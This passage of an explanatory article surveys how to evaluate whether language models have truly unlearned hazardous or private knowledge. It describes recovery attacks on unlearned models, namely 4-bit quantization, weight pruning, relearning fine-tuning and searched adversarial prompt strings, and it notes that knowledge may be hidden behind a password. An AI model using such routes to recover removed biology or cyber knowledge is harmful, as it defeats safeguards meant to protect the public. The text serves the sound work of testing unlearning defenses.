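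Knowledge can even return without any training. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, a step called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With N bits per weight, simple rounding replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

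Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. The step Δ is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 0, and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can easily erase them.

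When unlearning used a method that protects other knowledge, the models at full precision kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the wording of the models' answers overlapped with the correct text, so these are not multiple-choice scores. The table gives the overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, for questions about the news articles in the forget set.

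| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO plus retain training | 46.1 | 51.4 |

Rounding the weights raised the retrained model's overlap by only three points, but it raised the gradient-ascent model's by 21, almost to the level of the rounded original. Rounding to the nearest step uses only the weights, so it can't have added any information about the news.

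An informal replication in 2026 used TOFU and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.992 for the full model and 0.104 for a retrained one. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the probability from 0.028 to 0.672 after unlearning with gradient difference, and from 0.067 to 0.649 after RMU. The probability rose only from 0.088 to 0.210 after SimNPO, which had changed the weights two to four times as much as gradient difference had. Setting the smallest 30% of the weights to zero raised the probability above 0.93 for all three methods.

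The result for gradient difference is hard to reconcile with the birthday experiment, where the same method seemed to remove facts learned in fine-tuning. The models and settings differ, so it's unclear which result is more typical. But relearning tests may miss facts that rounding the weights would bring back, so anyone who plans to release weights should test the rounded versions too.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

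### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for the answer in the model's activations instead of its output. The evaluator records the activations h for each question and option, trains a simple classifier on some of the questions, and tests it on the rest. The classifier calculates a score

s = w·h + b

for each option and picks the highest, where w and b are numbers learned in training. The model's own weights don't change. If a probe finds the right answers when the model doesn't give them, the model may be computing the answers in its middle layers and losing them later.

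A probe can also learn superficial cues, such as the length of an answer option, so its accuracy means little until the evaluator has trained the same probe on a model that never knew the material. A failed probe is even less informative, because it only examines what the model computes in response to certain prompts, and the weights can hold facts that those prompts don't activate. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on RMU models, although jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge.

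### Methods built to resist relearning

Developers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse, but later tests weakened early claims of success. RepNoise, a 2024 method, adds noise to a model's activations for harmful text to make later training on such text difficult. Deeb and Roger searched more widely than usual for training settings and recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by training the original model. Resistance to a few standard settings is therefore weak evidence that unlearning is hard to reverse.

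Sondej and Yang suggest that relearning works so well because unlearning a fact also damages general representations, such as what "capital" means, that the model uses for many harmless facts. In their theory, training on the attacker's data repairs these representations because predicting that data also requires them, and the unlearned facts return. In 50 unlearning runs, relearning recovered only accuracy that was lost after general performance began to suffer.

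Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), is therefore designed to avoid changing the general representations. Training calculates each change to a layer's weights from the activations entering the layer and from gradients, which indicate how its output should change. CIR first finds the directions that are most common across the training texts and removes them from both the activations and the gradients, much as Arditi removed the junk direction from RMU's activations. It then calculates the weight change from what remains, which is more specific to the fact.

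Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered better than chance, training on 80% of them and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. After relearning, accuracy was still lower than before unlearning. The drop was 80 times as large as the best competing method's in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because accuracy barely fell with the competing method. For example, if it had fallen by half a point, a drop 80 times as large would be 40 points.

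A version without retain-set training still scored 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity after relearning. In a search for the best settings, the most successful version scored 37.4% in cybersecurity, compared with at least 55.2% for circuit breaking. That is a real improvement, but 37.4% would fail most thresholds based on a floor of 25%.

Some of the remaining accuracy may come from cues, such as the length of an answer. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cybersecurity questions and found that the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 where relearning had raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in that direction about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that relearning had partly taught the model to pick long answers.

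*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that relearning easily reverses changes to the dominant components of a model's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most, while changes to minor components last better. Its method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets the minor components, and the paper reports less recovery than with existing methods on WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and Years. CIR also avoids the dominant directions, so the two papers support each other to some extent.

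### Can the test itself teach the answers?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a recovery test may put information into the model that the evaluator then mistakes for information unlearning left behind. They also argue that the results depend too much on how the evaluator asks the questions.

Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They trained the model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known these authors, yet its accuracy on the new questions rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that let a model answer questions about people it has never read about. They describe the people in the questions as distinct, but with ten questions per author,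 a random split would put many authors in both the training and test sets. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary learning about the same author. Either effect would make a relearning test that split TOFU this way overestimate what the model had retained.

Another experiment concerns attacks that change only the prompt. Łucki and colleagues had used an automatic search to find 100 tokens that, placed before every question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the correct answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions takes

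1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string could contain all those answers.

That calculation gives only an upper limit on how much information the string held. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to less than 20 bits. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original, which contained more knowledge, but even so it is unlikely to have put the answers to more than a thousand other questions into the string.

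Feng and colleagues support their estimate with a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy of it on the WMDP-Bio test questions until the copy had memorised them, then used the copy and seven questions to find a string of tokens. When they put this string in front of questions to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the copy, or it may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. An evaluator who saw the same 14-point gain in a model that had undergone unlearning could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

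The results also depended on the scoring rule. With the string the search had found for the unlearned model, accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when they judged the text of the answers. Relearning also restored the letter scores much better than the text scores, especially after NPO. Relearning took fewer training examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, so an evaluator who picks the wrong format may recover little and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

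Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that an evaluation should add as little new information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They recommend stating an "injection budget" (a limit on the information an attack may add) and reporting results for several question formats side by side.

A rise in accuracy alone proves little, but the objection doesn't explain all of the recovery evidence. Rounding a model's weights adds no facts, and training it on school mathematics doesn't teach it virology. Even a model that learned to always pick the longest option would score only 46% on WMDP-Bio, far below the 69.5% that the RMU version reached after mathematics training.

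The remaining cases need a control model that never knew the material and goes through exactly the same training. The control should also learn anything the training itself teaches, whether facts, cues or the test format. The experiment with Phi-1.5 effectively provides such a control, as does Deeb and Roger's test of a model that had never seen the birthdays. For WMDP-Bio, the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data can serve as the control.

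### A second threshold, for accuracy after relearning

The sufficiency threshold applies to the unlearned model as its developer delivers it. A relearning threshold applies after the evaluator has trained it. If c is the control's accuracy on V after training on T, and t is the tolerance, the relearning threshold is

T_r = c + t(1 − c).

This is the earlier formula with c in place of the no-knowledge floor f. The two values can differ because training may make the control better at handling the questions.

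Suppose an ignorant model scores 35% before training and 37% after it. With a tolerance of 5%, the sufficiency threshold is 38.3% and the relearning threshold is 40.2%. An unlearned model that scores 33% before the same training and 52% after it meets the sufficiency threshold but fails the relearning threshold. Its score after training implies that it still holds about 24% of the answers.

The original model should also go through the same training and then score clearly above the control, for the same reason that Khan and colleagues require a gap before unlearning. The evaluator has to try the same settings on all three models, so that none gets more chances at a lucky score.

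Sampling error is a serious problem when V is small. The birthday control scored 31.2%, so a tolerance of 5% gives a relearning threshold of 34.6%. With 157 questions, an unlearned model would have to score below about 29% to bring its upper confidence limit under the threshold, so a model that did exactly as well as the control would fail. An evaluator can test on all the facts by dividing them into five parts and using each part once as V. With all 785 questions, the upper limit for a score of 31.2% is 33.9%, so the model passes. These calculations treat the control's accuracy as exact, which makes the test easier to pass.

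An evaluator who reports a pass also has to state how much training was allowed, because any model can learn a subject from scratch with enough training data. The evaluator should give the number of facts or tokens, the number of epochs, the format, and how many settings were tried. How strict the training limit must be depends on the data. If T and V are independent, more training on T can't teach the model V, and the evaluator can continue until accuracy stops rising. If the training data are textbooks or research papers on the subject, the limit should match the amount of training a realistic attacker could carry out.

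Passing the test still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide every fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts wouldn't recover the others. The knowledge might also be accessible only when the prompt contains a secret password, and training without the password might never recover it. Their test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because skills don't divide into independent parts.

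### Who needs a relearning test

Developers who publish a model's weights have the most need to test whether removed knowledge can be brought back. Anyone can then train the model further, and many users will do so for innocent reasons or will round the weights to 4 bits to save memory. The RMU version of Llama regained its biology knowledge when it was trained on mathematics problems, so hazardous knowledge could return without anyone intending it.

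A company that keeps a model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune it is in a similar position. Hu and colleagues include such customers among the possible attackers. Checking their data for dangerous content might not help much, since the text that brings the knowledge back can be harmless.

If customers can only send prompts, they can't use relearning to recover the knowledge, and Deeb and Roger concede that making knowledge hard enough to access may be all that safety requires. The company could then skip the relearning threshold, provided it claims only that the model doesn't reveal the knowledge in use. It would still need strong tests with hostile prompts. Deeb and Roger warn that these tests tend to overestimate a model's safety, because nobody can try every jailbreak. A relearning test might therefore be worth running even here, to find out how much knowledge could be exposed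 if a jailbreak succeeds or somebody steals the weights.

For personal data, Lizzo and Heck distinguish between "behavioral forgetting", which means that a model appears to have forgotten on a particular test, and "information inaccessibility", which means that nobody can recover the information by any of a specified set of methods. They argue that privacy requires the latter and propose three levels of testing:

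1. Ask the benchmark's own questions.
2. Ask for the same information in other ways, such as paraphrases, translations or other scripts.
3. Try to extract it with deliberate attacks, including relearning.

Lizzo and Heck's own experiments reach only the second level, but still exposed failures. Besides the failure in Hindi script after unlearning in English, they found that when Llama 3 unlearned in Hindi, the forgetting didn't carry over consistently to the other languages. The experiments use only one unlearning method, and the data is about invented authors, so real personal data might behave differently. They also say that no such testing can certify that a model has lost the information.

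Relearning tests for personal data have some practical advantages. Birthdays and addresses of unrelated people are close to independent, and if the model learned them in fine-tuning, retraining without them gives a suitable control. However, one person's record contains too few facts for a meaningful score. A developer could pool many deletion requests, train on some people's records and test on the others', but that would use personal data it should be deleting. The developer could avoid this by adding invented records to the training data beforehand and unlearning them together with the real ones.

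Lizzo and Heck accept that broader testing requires more resources and that a fixed benchmark can be a practical choice, as long as the developer claims success only on that benchmark. Such a benchmark would be enough for a shop that wants its chatbot to stop quoting last year's prices. The shop only needs to know that customers no longer see the old prices, because no one is harmed if they remain in the weights.
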